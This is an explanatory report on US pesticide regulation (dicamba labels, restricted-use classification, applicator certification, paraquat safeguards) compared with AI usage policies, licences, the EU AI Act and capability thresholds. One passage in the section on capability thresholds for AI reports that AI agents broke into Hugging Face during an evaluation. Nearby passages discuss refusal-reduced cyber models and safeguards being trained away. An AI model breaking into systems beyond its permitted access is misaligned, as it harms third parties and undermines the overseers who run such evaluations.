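*Pesticide Problems, Part 2* (Hockenberry, Coppess and Endres, 2026) quotes the hearings at which the Nixon administration asked Congress for power over how buyers used pesticides. David Dominick, an assistant administrator at EPA, said the defect of regulating by label was the lack of direct authority over use. Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, said he would prefer "definite control of particular uses". Parke Brinkley, president of the pesticide makers' trade association, also wanted control over use to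 be an important part of the law.

Other witnesses doubted that labels were effective. Charles Fabrikant, another EPA official, said labels had not prevented hazards because people were unlikely to follow the directions. Cynthia Wilson of the Audubon Society, a conservation group, told the Senate Commerce Committee that many people did not bother to read labels and others could not understand them because they were contradictory or confusing. Charles Black, from Michigan's natural resources department, questioned whether "a farmer or even a Ph. D. or a senator" could fully understand the fine print, especially on small containers.

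The entomologist Robert van den Bosch said that farmers got most of their advice from salesmen whose first loyalty was to the chemical companies, and that a grower who suffered a loss had no chance of compensation.

This testimony came from people with positions to defend, and Hockenberry and colleagues quote no surveys that measured how many users ignored labels. But the witnesses described two separate problems, and the 1972 Act solved only the one Dominick raised, by making the label binding and so giving EPA authority over users. It did not help users who could not understand the label, and it exposed them to penalties for their mistakes.

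### The February 2026 dicamba label

The Stryax label is 44 pages long and follows a 14-page notice of the terms that Bayer must meet. Hockenberry and colleagues found that the other two dicamba labels were similar in length and thought "label" was almost a misnomer for them.

A certified applicator must complete dicamba training every year. The applicator must also check Bayer's website for new or state-specific labelling within the seven days before spraying, and EPA's bulletins within the six months before. Before opening the container, the applicator must consult a registry of sensitive crops, look over all the adjacent fields, add up the runoff points and get the National Weather Service's forecast highs for the day of spraying and the next day.

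Spraying may begin one hour after sunrise and must end two hours before sunset. The wind, measured at the height of the spray nozzles or above, must stay between 3 and 10 mph. The minimum is needed because still air often accompanies a temperature inversion, in which a layer of warm air traps droplets near the ground that can later move in unpredictable directions. Spraying during an inversion is unlawful even if the wind is within the limits. The applicator may not spray when there are sensitive plants on an adjacent downwind field, and must stop if the wind shifts towards such plants during the job.

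Under the temperature rules, a farmer who grows 1,000 acres of dicamba-tolerant crops in one county, with a forecast high of 88°F, may spray 500 acres that day and none the next, and may treat the rest on the third day if the weather allows. If the forecast is 84°F, there is no such limit. But if the farmer has sprayed 600 acres by early afternoon and the temperature then reaches 86°F, the farmer must stop immediately. A hired applicator has to ask the farmer how many acres the farm has in the county, because the limit applies to the grower's total.

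The label requires records of 24 items for each application, including wind speed at every refill, nozzle pressure, start and finish times, and receipts for the additives.

Even careful readers can mistake what the label requires. EPA's web page for the public lists a ban on spraying within 48 hours before expected rain, and Hockenberry and colleagues repeat it. The rain ban on the Stryax label is narrower and applies only when the forecast for the next 48 hours is for more rain than the soil can hold. The label is the binding text, so a farmer who relied on EPA's summary would miss some days when spraying is lawful.

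States have added their own limits. *Production Blog* (2026), from the farm news service DTN, lists Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota and South Dakota, whose requirements came out with the federal label. Illinois does not allow dicamba spraying on soybeans if the forecast high is 85°F or more. In AgWeb's *Know The Rules For Dicamba Use In Your State*, Kevin Johnson of the Illinois Soybean Association gives the example of a farmer who has loaded a sprayer at 10 a.m., when it is 78°F, but may not spray that day because the forecast high is 85°F or 86°F.

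### Counting the lawful hours

Hockenberry and colleagues ask how many hours these limits leave for spraying in a season. University weed scientists had tried to work this out for earlier dicamba labels by comparing the rules with past weather records.

| Who counted | Month and place | Rules applied | Lawful hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | June 2017, near West Lafayette, Indiana | Label in force in 2017 | 334 |
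| Purdue | June 2017, west-central Indiana | Revised label for 2018 | 44 |
| Ohio State | June 2017, Dayton, Ohio | Revised label for 2018 | 77 |
| Purdue | June 2018, west-central Indiana | Wind and time-of-day limits announced in October 2018 | 39 |

The first figure, from DTN's *Dicamba Questions* (2017), is 46% of all the hours in the month. The second, from Unglesbee's *Plan B for Dicamba* (2018), included only two full eight-hour days. Iowa State University Extension's *New dicamba labels limit application timing* (2017) explains much of the drop. EPA had cut the maximum wind speed for spraying from 15 to 10 mph and allowed spraying only between sunrise and sunset.

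Ohio State University Extension's *The difficulty in legally applying dicamba* gives the fullest account of its method. The researchers took hourly records from Dayton's airport and assumed that an applicator would work from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. every day, giving 390 possible hours. They removed hours with too much or too little wind, days with rain and days before rain, leaving 77 hours. They ignored inversions and gusts, so the true number was probably lower. They also give Purdue's count for June 2017 as 48 hours, not 44.

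By their estimate, a sprayer with a 100-foot boom could cover about 170 acres an hour at 15 mph, the top speed the 2026 label allows. At that rate, 77 hours would be enough for about 13,000 acres, but the hours were unevenly spread. In the second half of June, only three days had at least two lawful hours, and those days totaled 11 hours, enough for 1,870 acres. Many farmers could have finished in time if their fields were ready early in the month, but a contractor serving several farms or a farmer whose weeds came up late might not have.

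Farmers have a strong reason to spray in the wind instead of waiting for it to drop, because weeds grow quickly. EPA says that Palmer amaranth can grow three inches a day, and Bayer recommends treating weeds while they are under four inches tall. If a farmer waits two days, the weeds may outgrow that size.

None of these counts applies the 2026 label in full. Purdue Extension's *Dicamba Use in Soybean*, the source of the 39-hour figure, used the same wind and time-of-day limits that EPA kept in 2026, and it also excluded times when fields were too wet for equipment. The Dayton researchers excluded every day before rain, while the 2026 label excludes only days before heavy rain, so the rain rule may now be looser than it was in 2018. The temperature rule is new. When the Dayton researchers removed hours above 85°F, the total fell only from 77 to 70, but the 2026 rule would affect more hours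 because it depends on the highest temperature of the whole day and of the day after. Between 85°F and 95°F, however, it usually halves the acreage and does not ban spraying. In KCUR's report, weed scientists also describe the new rules as a mix of tighter and looser ones.

### How well users follow the label

Purdue's weed scientists described the rules that applicators most often broke in 2017 and 2018, when there were thousands of reports of dicamba damage. Many seemed to have sprayed while the wind was blowing towards sensitive crops, and many seemed to have checked the average wind speed but overlooked gusts. Others left no buffer next to a sensitive crop because the wind was blowing away from it. The scientists give no figures for how many applicators broke each rule.

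Purdue suggested that applicators ignored the rule on wind direction partly because earlier labels had not defined sensitive areas well or set a distance. The 2026 label lists sensitive plants by name and sets the buffer at 240 feet. But the outright ban depends on whether the plants are on an "adjacent" field, and the drift section does not specify how close a field must be to count as adjacent. The wind speed limit now applies to sustained wind, averaged over two minutes. This gives applicators a clear number to meet, but a short gust above 10 mph does not by itself break the rule, even though Purdue had strongly recommended not spraying on gusty days.

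Applicators also had to keep learning new rules. In October 2018, EPA revised the dicamba directions for the third time in three years, according to the Office of Indiana State Chemist's *2019 Dicamba FAQ* (2019).

Language is another barrier. The Loveland Products (2021) label for the weedkiller clopyralid has a sentence in Spanish advising anyone who does not understand the label to find someone to explain it in detail. The Stryax label gives its child-safety warning in English and Spanish, but its directions for use are in English, and they bind even workers who cannot read them.

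In addition to the label, EPA's terms require Bayer to teach applicators what counts as a buffer, how to recognise an inversion and how to calculate the half-acreage limit, using real examples. Bayer must also make sure that retailers explain the required additives before selling Stryax. EPA evidently did not expect certified professionals to work out these rules from the 44-page label alone.

Reading labels more carefully would not prevent all damage. Purdue warned that dicamba can leave the field even when an applicator does everything "per the label", because it can evaporate, travel on dust, hang in a temperature inversion or move with runoff. Kim Erndt-Pitcher, of the Illinois conservation group Prairie Rivers Network, told KCUR that farmers had been given "extremely technical, long labels to follow, and it's still causing injury". Damage figures alone cannot show whether the instructions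 were inadequate or people failed to follow them. EPA therefore requires Bayer to report every damage claim it receives, whether or not anyone misused the product.

### Usage policies and model licences

AI developers also write instructions for users, in usage policies that set the terms on which customers may use their models. Anthropic's policy of September 2025, for example, bans uses such as developing weapons. It also requires a business that gives consumers AI-generated advice in fields such as law, health care or finance to disclose its use of AI and have a qualified professional review the output.

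AI providers' usage policies bind customers by contract, and only those who have accepted them. A customer who breaks one may lose the account and could face a lawsuit from the provider. Unlike off-label pesticide use, however, breaking the policy is not in itself an offence. Providers write and change these policies without a regulator's approval.

A pesticide user may do only what the label permits, apart from the exceptions in the statute, whereas an AI customer may generally do anything lawful that the usage policy does not prohibit. The broader permission suits a general-purpose model, since no developer could list every acceptable use in advance, but a harmful use nobody foresaw is likely to be allowed until the provider changes the policy.

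In practice, a usage policy may still control behaviour better than a pesticide label, because a provider with structured access can block a forbidden request, while a pesticide maker can only print the prohibition on the label.

Developers of open-weight models have no such control and rely on licences. Meta's licence for its Llama models incorporates an acceptable-use policy published on a website, much as the Stryax label incorporates material on Bayer's website. BigScience, the research collaboration that released the BLOOM model in 2022, used a licence that requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to impose the same use restrictions on the next recipient. This resembles the rule against removing a pesticide's label, but it is a private obligation, and the developer may never learn who has a copy. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, so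 it is uncertain how far a licence binds someone who obtained the file without agreeing to it. Some developers impose no use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use.

### The EU's duty to follow instructions

The closest legal counterpart to section 12(a)(2)(G) is Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These organisations, which the Act calls deployers, must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow the system's instructions for use. They must also monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

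Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the company that provides the system writes the instructions. They must describe the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, any foreseeable misuse that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. For most high-risk systems the provider checks its own compliance, so no official approves the wording before sale. Users' duty to follow the instructions is also narrower than under FIFRA, which covers household users, while the EU duty exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

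The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The EU AI Act also treats new uses differently from FIFRA. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's legal duties if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. A company that adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants would have to test and document the system as if it had built it. Under FIFRA, a farmer who wants to use a pesticide on an unlisted crop must usually wait for someone to get the use approved.

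## How EPA decides which products are restricted

A binding label protects people only if users can understand and follow it. When EPA doubts that they can, it may bar the general public from using a product, as it has with the dicamba weedkillers. EPA calls this decision classification and usually makes it when it registers a product.

### The test in the statute

Section 3(d) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act requires EPA to classify a pesticide by the effects of using it as directed or in line with common practice. If such use "will not generally cause" unreasonable adverse effects, EPA classifies the product for general use. If it "may generally cause" them without further restrictions, EPA must classify it for restricted use. Injury to the person applying the product counts as an adverse effect. On a plain reading, the difference between "will not" and "may"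 means a doubtful product should be restricted.

If the danger is poisoning through the skin or lungs, only certified applicators and people under their direct supervision may apply the product. For other dangers, EPA can either require a certified applicator or write a regulation that imposes some other restriction. Anyone the regulation harms has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

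The statute requires EPA to classify every pesticide for either general or restricted use. Under its rules in the eCFR, however, EPA does not normally classify products for general use, and products it has not restricted "remain unclassified". EPA has still reviewed these products through registration.

### The toxicity thresholds

Under the detailed criteria, which date from 1988, EPA must reach four conclusions before it limits a product to certified applicators:

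- The product exceeds a hazard threshold, or other evidence shows that it poses a serious hazard that restriction could reduce.
- Its label is not enough to deal with that hazard.
- Restriction would lower the risk.
- The fall in risk would be greater than the loss of benefits.

The thresholds for swallowing and skin contact use the LD50, the dose per kilogram of body weight that kills half of a group of test animals. A lower LD50 means a more poisonous product. The inhalation thresholds use the LC50, the concentration in air that kills half the animals, based on a four-hour exposure. EPA sets one group of thresholds for products used in homes and institutions and another for all other products, which are mostly farm and industrial.

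| Hazard | Home and institutional products | All other products |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowing | LD50 of 1.5 g/kg or less, as diluted for use | LD50 of 50 mg/kg or less, as sold |
| Skin contact | LD50 of 2,000 mg/kg or less, as sold | LD50 of 200 mg/kg or less as sold, or 16 g/kg or less as diluted |
| Breathing | LC50 of 0.5 mg per litre of air or less | LC50 of 0.05 mg per litre of air or less |
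| Eyes | Corrosive, or damage or irritation lasting more than 7 days | Corrosive, or damage or irritation lasting more than 21 days |
| Skin damage | Corrosive, or severe irritation at 72 hours | Corrosive |
| Long-term harm | May cause significant chronic or delayed effects in normal use | The same |

For skin contact and breathing, EPA's toxicity threshold for restricting household products is a tenth of its threshold for farm products. The thresholds for swallowing are harder to compare because EPA tests household products after dilution and farm products as they come from the container. If people were as sensitive as the test animals, 15 grams (about a tablespoon) of a diluted household product at the threshold would kill half of the 10-kilogram toddlers who swallowed it.

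The thresholds for wildlife apply to outdoor products and compare toxicity with likely exposure. EPA considers restricting a product if normal use would leave residues in the food of birds or wild mammals at a fifth or more of the concentration that kills half the test animals. For fish and other aquatic life, the threshold is a tenth. For example, if half the test fish die at 10 micrograms per litre, EPA would consider restricting a product that leaves 1 microgram per litre in a stream. EPA can also consider restricting products that harm the growth, reproduction or numbers of wild species, and highly toxic granules that birds or mammals are likely to come into significant contact with.

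"Outdoor" is a broad term here and includes chemicals that a paper mill adds to its process water, because their effects extend beyond the building.

A product can also become a candidate for restriction without meeting any of these thresholds. EPA may rely on field studies, monitoring or accident records, so it can restrict a product that looked acceptable in the laboratory but has injured people in use.

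### When a label is enough

A product that exceeds a threshold can still go on open sale if better label wording would deal with the hazard. EPA accepts the wording only if the product passes all of these tests:

- Following the directions takes no complex procedure that calls for special training or experience.
- Users need no equipment or protective clothing that the public could not reasonably get.
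- Small mistakes would do little or no significant harm.
- Correct use would cause little or no significant delayed or indirect harm, for example through build-up in animals or movement away from the site.
- Common habits would not undo the directions.

The training test is the main link between the label and certification. A product whose label requires the user to measure wind at nozzle height and add up runoff points, as the 2026 dicamba labels do, would almost certainly fail it. The test on small mistakes matters as much, because even a careful user will sometimes misread a dose. EPA therefore decides whether to restrict a product partly by how much harm an ordinary user's small mistake would cause.

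These tests require EPA to predict what untrained users will do, but the rules do not specify what evidence it needs. Whether a product has "few or no significant adverse effects" is also a matter of judgement, unlike an LD50, so two reviewers could agree on every laboratory figure and still disagree about whether the public can use the product safely.

### Three restricted products

Syngenta's weedkiller Gramoxone 3LB is 43.9% paraquat. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) restricts nearly all paraquat products because of their "use and accident history" and human toxicological data. The restriction therefore rests on what has happened to people as well as on animal tests.

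According to Oregon's (2025) list of restricted products, the insecticide Aceto Bifenthrin 2EC is restricted because it is toxic to fish and other aquatic organisms, and Mitomax 6EC, which kills mites, is restricted because of its effects on the eyes. Mitomax mainly endangers the person handling it, whereas the insecticide endangers life in streams, which a trained applicator can protect by keeping the spray away from the water.

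Oregon also lists an atrazine weedkiller because of concerns about ground and surface water. Certification is a less obvious remedy here, because although an applicator can avoid spills and keep away from wells, pollution can also build up from many farms that each follow the label.

### How many products are restricted

EPA's *Restricted Use Product Summary Report* (6 March 2025) lists the restricted products by name, company and ingredient but gives no totals. It has 45 pages with about 23 entries each, or roughly 1,000 products. That estimate includes products registered by states for special local needs and a few experimental permits.

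The list has far fewer active ingredients than products, because many companies sell the same chemical under their own brands. Bifenthrin, atrazine, paraquat and the insecticide lambda-cyhalothrin recur throughout it. EPA does not total the active ingredients either. The Code of Federal Regulations has a table of restricted chemicals, but it is a poor guide to what is restricted now, because EPA can restrict a product by notifying the company, without changing the table. The table names at least 28 ingredients but omits atrazine and bifenthrin, and its latest recorded amendment dates from 1995.

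The list of restricted-use products is more varied than the word "pesticide" suggests. It includes ship paints that stop barnacles growing on hulls, creosote for preserving timber, 93% sulphuric acid, industrial sanitisers and the chemicals that the US Fish and Wildlife Service uses against sea lampreys. Strength alone does not explain why products are listed, since one lawn fertiliser on the list contains only 0.029% bifenthrin.

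According to EPA's page *Restricted-Use Pesticides*, archived in 2008, restricted products made up "about a quarter of total pesticides used". The page does not specify whether this was measured by weight, sales or number of applications, and the share may have changed since.

States can restrict additional products. Massachusetts (2026) keeps a separate list of state-restricted products, many of them restricted to protect groundwater. It also restricts a lawn herbicide for containing 20% or more of the weedkiller 2,4-D. A product that anyone can buy in one state may therefore be unavailable to most buyers in another.

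### One product with two classes

EPA can restrict some uses of a product and leave others open. For example, the federal table leaves products containing 2% or less zinc phosphide, a rodent poison, unclassified for use in and around buildings. Baits for outdoor use away from buildings are restricted because other animals may eat them. Bonide Orchard Mouse Bait, also 2% strength, is on the restricted list.

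If one label covers both general and restricted uses, the statute requires the company to separate the two sets of directions clearly, and EPA may require different packaging. When EPA restricts some uses of a product by regulation, the company can avoid a mixed label by dropping those uses or by splitting the registration into two products, one with the restricted uses and one without. The two products can have the same formula but differ in their directions and in who may buy them.

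This keeps the restrictions on a chemical's dangerous uses from applying to its harmless ones, but it relies on buyers to follow the label. Someone who buys the unrestricted version can physically use it in the restricted way, though federal law forbids this as off-label use.

EPA can change a product's classification. To restrict a use that was open, it must notify the registrant at least 45 days in advance and publish the proposal. After a restriction made by regulation takes effect, the registrant has 120 days to at least put a sticker stating the new terms on each product, and 270 days to switch to a fully revised label. A registrant can also petition to have a restriction lifted. EPA must answer within 60 days, and the registrant can challenge a refusal in court.

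For some products, applicators need training beyond ordinary certification. One example is the M-44 sodium cyanide capsule, which releases a poisonous gas and which government agents have used to kill coyotes.

### Weighing the loss of benefits

When a pesticide is limited to certified applicators, a farmer may have to get certified or hire someone who is, and a householder may have to live with the pest. The rules therefore allow EPA to restrict a product only if doing so would reduce its risks more than its benefits.

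The same condition applies to the other restrictions EPA can impose by regulation, on a product's composition, packaging, labelling, uses or sale. EPA must also find that the product may cause unreasonable adverse effects without them. A measure that made a product slightly safer but put it out of reach of most people who needed it would fail the first condition. The rules give no formula for comparing the reduction in risk with the loss of benefits, so this part of the decision is as open to dispute as the approval test.

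### The alternative for household rat poisons

This balance was hard to strike for household rat poisons. The most powerful, called second-generation anticoagulants, stop blood from clotting and can kill a rodent after one feeding. They also stay in its body, so they can poison an owl or fox that eats it. Children and pets sometimes eat the bait. Restricting the poisons to certified applicators would have prevented many of these accidents but left many households without a cheap way to kill rats.

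In January 2007 EPA proposed restricted-use status for these poisons. Its final decision, in May 2008, left out that requirement and changed how companies could sell them:

- **Package.** Consumer packs could hold no more than one pound of bait. Second-generation poisons could be sold only in much larger packs, of at least eight pounds for farm use and 16 pounds for professional pest controllers.
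- **Bait form.** Consumer products had to come with a bait station, a box that lets mice in but keeps children's hands out. Loose bait, such as pellets, was no longer allowed.
- **Sales channel.** Makers of second-generation poisons had to keep them out of shops aimed at consumers, such as supermarkets and hardware stores.

EPA imposed these limits through the terms of each registration, and companies had until June 2011 to comply. Reckitt Benckiser, which made the d-CON brand, refused. EPA moved to cancel 12 of the company's products in 2013, and Reckitt Benckiser agreed the next year to withdraw them. It stopped shipping them to shops in March 2015, nearly seven years after EPA's decision on the limits.

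Before the change, US poison centres received more than 10,000 reports a year of young children exposed to rodent poisons. Reports involving the long-acting anticoagulants were lower in the following decade, as EPA had hoped. This is weaker evidence that the change worked than it appears, because calls about all substances were also falling, d-CON's older products stayed in shops until 2015, and most exposed children had never become seriously ill. Some manufacturers also switched to bromethalin, a nerve poison with no antidote, so counting only anticoagulant cases would overstate the gain.

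The sales limits worked best against the danger they directly addressed, a child finding loose bait at home. They protected wildlife less, because farmers and pest controllers could still put out second-generation baits. In November 2022 EPA returned to its original idea and proposed restricting all of these products to certified applicators.

### Capability thresholds for AI

AI developers also use thresholds to decide when a model needs tighter control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets "High" and "Critical" levels for cyber capability. In the April 2025 version, a High model would remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, and a Critical model could, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

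In August 2026 OpenAI judged that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, had reached High but not Critical, but it gave them different access rules. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two access tiers for approved security workers and reports how often the models answered requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login.

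| Access | What the user gets | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-5.6 Sol, with an outer layer of safeguards that screens requests | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without that outer layer | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less often | 95.0% |

Removing the outer layer made almost no difference on this test, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses most of these requests. OpenAI recommends the Blue tier for less sensitive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. The Red tier mainly offers a model that is more willing to help, though not always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity, and it did better on one test of turning known flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on another test of finding and reporting flaws, and on a harder test of writing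 attacks.

EPA does not restrict a pesticide solely because its LD50 is low. It also considers whether a milder safeguard, the wording of the label, is enough. Similarly, a High rating does not by itself close a model to the public if milder safeguards are enough, and OpenAI relies on refusals and screening.

Anthropic's release of one model as two products resembles a split registration. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards and is for a limited group of customers. Unlike an unrestricted pesticide, the general version can refuse a forbidden request, but only while its safeguards hold up against people who try to get around them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the file can train the refusals away.

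The larger difference is that EPA sets and applies the thresholds for pesticides, using toxicity data the company supplies, while OpenAI writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber was below Critical before it published the system card, which describes the model's safety tests. In the same announcement, it reported that the model had helped find more than 400 flaws in one operating system's core that could give an attacker greater control. The rating could still be right, because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it unaided in a well-defended system, but outsiders had little evidence to check it against.

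AI capability is also harder to measure than toxicity. An LD50 comes from a standard test that another laboratory can repeat. A capability score depends on how much time and help the tester gives the model. On the harder test of writing attacks, the gap between OpenAI's two models narrowed when OpenAI raised their limit from 300 steps to 600. A regulator that wanted to copy EPA's thresholds would have to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

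EPA's use of accident history would be easier to copy, but it would not always justify restricting customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Limiting who could buy the models involved would not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was using them. Under EPA's criteria, the incident would count as evidence of a serious hazard but would not justify restricting customers, because such a restriction has to lower the risk.

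## How people qualify to buy restricted products

States issue most of the certificates people need for restricted products, under minimum standards that EPA sets. The dealer checks the certificate at the sale, and the certified applicator is responsible for any uncertified workers who do the spraying.

### At the dealer's counter

EPA's minimum standards are in part 171 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025) reprints. They require each state to make retail dealers record every sale of a restricted product and keep the record for at least two years. The record must include the buyer's name and address, the product, the quantity and the date, as well as the certificate's number, expiry date, issuing agency and relevant categories of work.

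If an uncertified farmer buys the product for a certified applicator to apply, the dealer still needs the applicator's certificate details. Section 11 of FIFRA (*Use of restricted use pesticides; applicators* in the U.S. Code) also lets EPA require dealers to hold a state licence.

The dealer does not judge whether the buyer is competent, and the required record does not include the buyer's planned use of the product. Each dealership keeps its own records, and nobody has to compare them when someone buys from several shops. The records are more useful for tracing a purchase after an accident than for spotting a suspicious buyer beforehand.

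### Commercial and private certificates

About one million people hold certificates, according to *Federal Insecticide Fungicide Rodenticide Act (FIFRA)* (2025), a summary by AAPCO, the association of state pesticide officials. The table gives the federal minimum for each kind of user, and states may require more.

| | Commercial applicator | Private applicator | Uncertified worker under supervision |
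|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 | 18, or 16 for some work under a close relative who is a private applicator |
| Proof of competence | A written general exam and a written exam for each category of work | A written exam or an approved training course, as the state chooses | Safety training within the past 12 months, or an equivalent |
| Renewal | At least every five years, by exam or continuing education | The same | Safety training every 12 months |
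| Records of each application | Customer, place, area, crop or site, time, product, amount and applicator, for two years | Product, amount, approximate date and place, for two years, if the state has no rule of its own | None of their own |

Candidates for the commercial exam must show photo identification, and a proctor watches them throughout. They may use only reference material that the proctor hands out and collects. The general paper covers ten subjects, including first aid, equipment and the environment. Candidates must know that off-label use is illegal and how to tell mandatory label wording from advisory wording. A contractor who fumigates grain stores would usually also have to pass a fumigation exam.

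Private applicators must be able to read and understand labels, and must show practical knowledge of eleven subjects. They need additional certification for fumigation, for spraying from aircraft, and for two poisons that kill predators such as coyotes.

A certificate is valid only in the area covered by the programme that issued it, though a state may accept one from another state with comparable standards. Researchers who use restricted products in laboratories need no certificate, and neither do doctors and vets who apply them to patients.

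### Why EPA cannot make farmers sit an exam

Section 11 bars EPA from requiring private applicators to take an exam. If a state has no approved certification plan, EPA must run a programme there, without an exam for private applicators. In a state that has a plan, a private applicator meets the federal standard by completing a form. EPA may require the form to include a statement that the applicator has taken an approved training course, but the course may not have a compulsory exam. Congress added the provision on forms in 1975, three years after it created the certification system.

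The ban on requiring exams applies only to EPA, so a state can choose to test its farmers. A farmer in one state may therefore have to pass a supervised exam to buy a weedkiller that a farmer in a neighboring state can buy after attending a course. The course must cover the same subjects as the exam, but attendance is weaker evidence that the farmer understood them.

One argument for the lighter rule is that private applicators mostly farm the land they treat, so they suffer much of the harm from their own mistakes. The argument is weaker for drift, which damages a neighbour's crops, and for poisoning, which can injure hired workers.

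Section 11 also prohibits EPA from requiring private applicators to keep records. Congress later directed the Department of Agriculture to require every certified applicator to keep records of restricted products. Government agencies may use the records for surveys but may not publish anything that would identify an individual grower. A health professional treating someone who may have been exposed can also obtain the records.

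### Uncertified workers in the field

Because the U.S. Code lets a certified applicator supervise from elsewhere, part 171 adds several duties that the applicator must carry out first:

- Make sure the worker has had safety training, and instruction on the equipment, in the past 12 months.
- Explain the label's requirements for that product and site, in a way the worker can understand.
- Give the worker access to the label throughout the job, and check that the worker wears any protective clothing it requires.
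- Check before each day's work that the equipment is in proper working order.
- Give the worker a way to contact the applicator immediately.

For example, a 16-year-old could spray a restricted weedkiller from a tractor on her father's farm while he was in town, provided he was certified, had met these conditions and could be reached by phone. She could not use a fumigant or spray from an aircraft. If the label required a certified applicator to be present, her father would have to be there while she sprayed.

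Some labels give directions only in English. The requirement for instructions the worker can understand partly makes up for this, because the applicator may have to find a translator. But if the wind turns towards a neighbour's tomatoes, an applicator who is away from the field depends on the worker to notice and call. Part 171 sets no limit on how many workers one applicator may supervise. A commercial applicator must keep records of the workers' training for two years, but a private applicator does not have to. States may prohibit uncertified people from using restricted products altogether.

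### What the 2017 revision changed

Many of these requirements date from January 2017, when EPA rewrote part 171. The older standard for private applicators, 40 CFR 171.5, was much shorter. It required farmers to be able to follow the label, mix the right concentration, and recognise poisoning symptoms and local environmental hazards. States had to verify this through a certification system.

The revision described the subjects in far more detail and added the training requirements for uncertified workers. EPA had proposed a minimum age of 18, but the final rule lets 16- and 17-year-olds work under close relatives. EPA also considered measuring continuing education in 50-minute units. According to EPA's *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017), the final rule limits certificates to five years but leaves the number of training hours to each state, whose programme EPA reviews.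 States can therefore fit training to local farming, but the same certificate can represent different amounts of study in different states.

States had to send EPA revised plans by 4 March 2020 to keep their existing ones in force. An old plan could then continue until EPA ruled on the new one, or until 4 November 2023 at the latest, more than six years after the revision took effect. EPA amended this timetable in December 2021 and August 2022.

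When EPA approved a state's new plan, it could let the old plan continue for a while, and each state had to propose its own schedule for introducing the new one. Part 171 therefore shows when the states' old authority had to end, but not how many states now apply the new standards in full. States must also report each year how many certificates they issue and renew, but those numbers would not show whether they have rewritten their exams and courses.

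### Paraquat and the soft-drink bottle

Paraquat, the weedkiller in Gramoxone, is a test of how much certification can achieve. A single sip can kill, and there is no antidote. EPA has restricted all paraquat products and approved none for use around homes, so in principle no ordinary household should have any.

In 2013 the California Poison Control System and the national association of poison centres wrote to EPA about deaths in California's San Joaquin Valley. According to EPA's *Paraquat Dichloride*, the association cited 50 deaths from paraquat, at least 12 of them caused by accidentally drinking it from a beverage container. EPA then reviewed reports from companies and found 27 deaths up to 2014. At least eight were accidental, and in all eight someone had moved the paraquat into a drinks container, which the label already prohibited in capital letters.

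One of the people who died was an eight-year-old boy, who in 2008 drank paraquat from a soft-drink bottle on a garage window sill. His older brother had left it there after using it on weeds around the house. The brother had got it from a family friend who was a certified applicator, so the sale to the friend may have been lawful. In 2003, a 49-year-old man poured paraquat into a coffee cup because its bottle was deteriorating, then drank from the cup by mistake. Certification restricts who can buy a product, but it gives the dealer no control over where the product goes after the sale.

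EPA ordered new safeguards for paraquat in 2016. They barred uncertified workers from using it, even under supervision, according to *Poison Prevention is Goal of New Paraquat Certified Applicator Training* from the University of Nebraska's CropWatch. The restriction covers mixing and loading as well as spraying. Certified applicators must take special training before using paraquat. They must repeat it every three years and keep proof, according to Ohio State University's *New Requirements for Paraquat* (2018). Dealers must also supply a warning card with each purchase.

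The most direct change was to require a closed system on packs of less than 120 gallons. EPA says the system is designed to make it impossible to transfer paraquat anywhere except into application equipment. This is more likely than training to stop people pouring paraquat into other containers, because many who did this had already ignored a prominent warning. Training could still help applicators who had never read the label, and it might discourage them from giving paraquat to friends.

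Companies submitted the new paraquat labels in March 2018, but the training did not become available until March 2019. Paraquat manufacturers wrote the course and EPA approved it, according to EPA's *Paraquat Certified Applicator Training to Prevent Poisonings Now Available* (2019).

Counts of paraquat poisonings before the change vary with the database and the years covered. *Magnitude and characteristics of acute paraquat- and diquat-related illnesses in the US* combined three surveillance systems and found 300 acute illnesses linked to paraquat between 1998 and 2011, including 24 deaths. EPA usually cites 17 deaths since 2000 from accidentally drinking paraquat, three of them involving children. At least three more people died after getting it on their skin or in their eyes at work.

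No comparable series covers later years. EPA reported 17 deaths when it announced the final measures and again in March 2019. That could mean nobody died in between, but EPA may have repeated an old total, and the new containers and labels had barely reached the market by then. The measures are well aimed at the known cause of these deaths, but it is unclear from the published counts whether they worked.

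### Restrictions compared with bans

Other countries have a longer record on paraquat, though their main problem is people who drink it deliberately. *Paraquat at 63* (Utyasheva, Amarasinghe and Eddleston, 2025) reviewed 71 documents on how governments have regulated the herbicide. It found that bans reduced poisonings and deaths, while restrictions on sale and use often did not. Many countries banned paraquat after restrictions had failed, and at least 74 no longer allow it.

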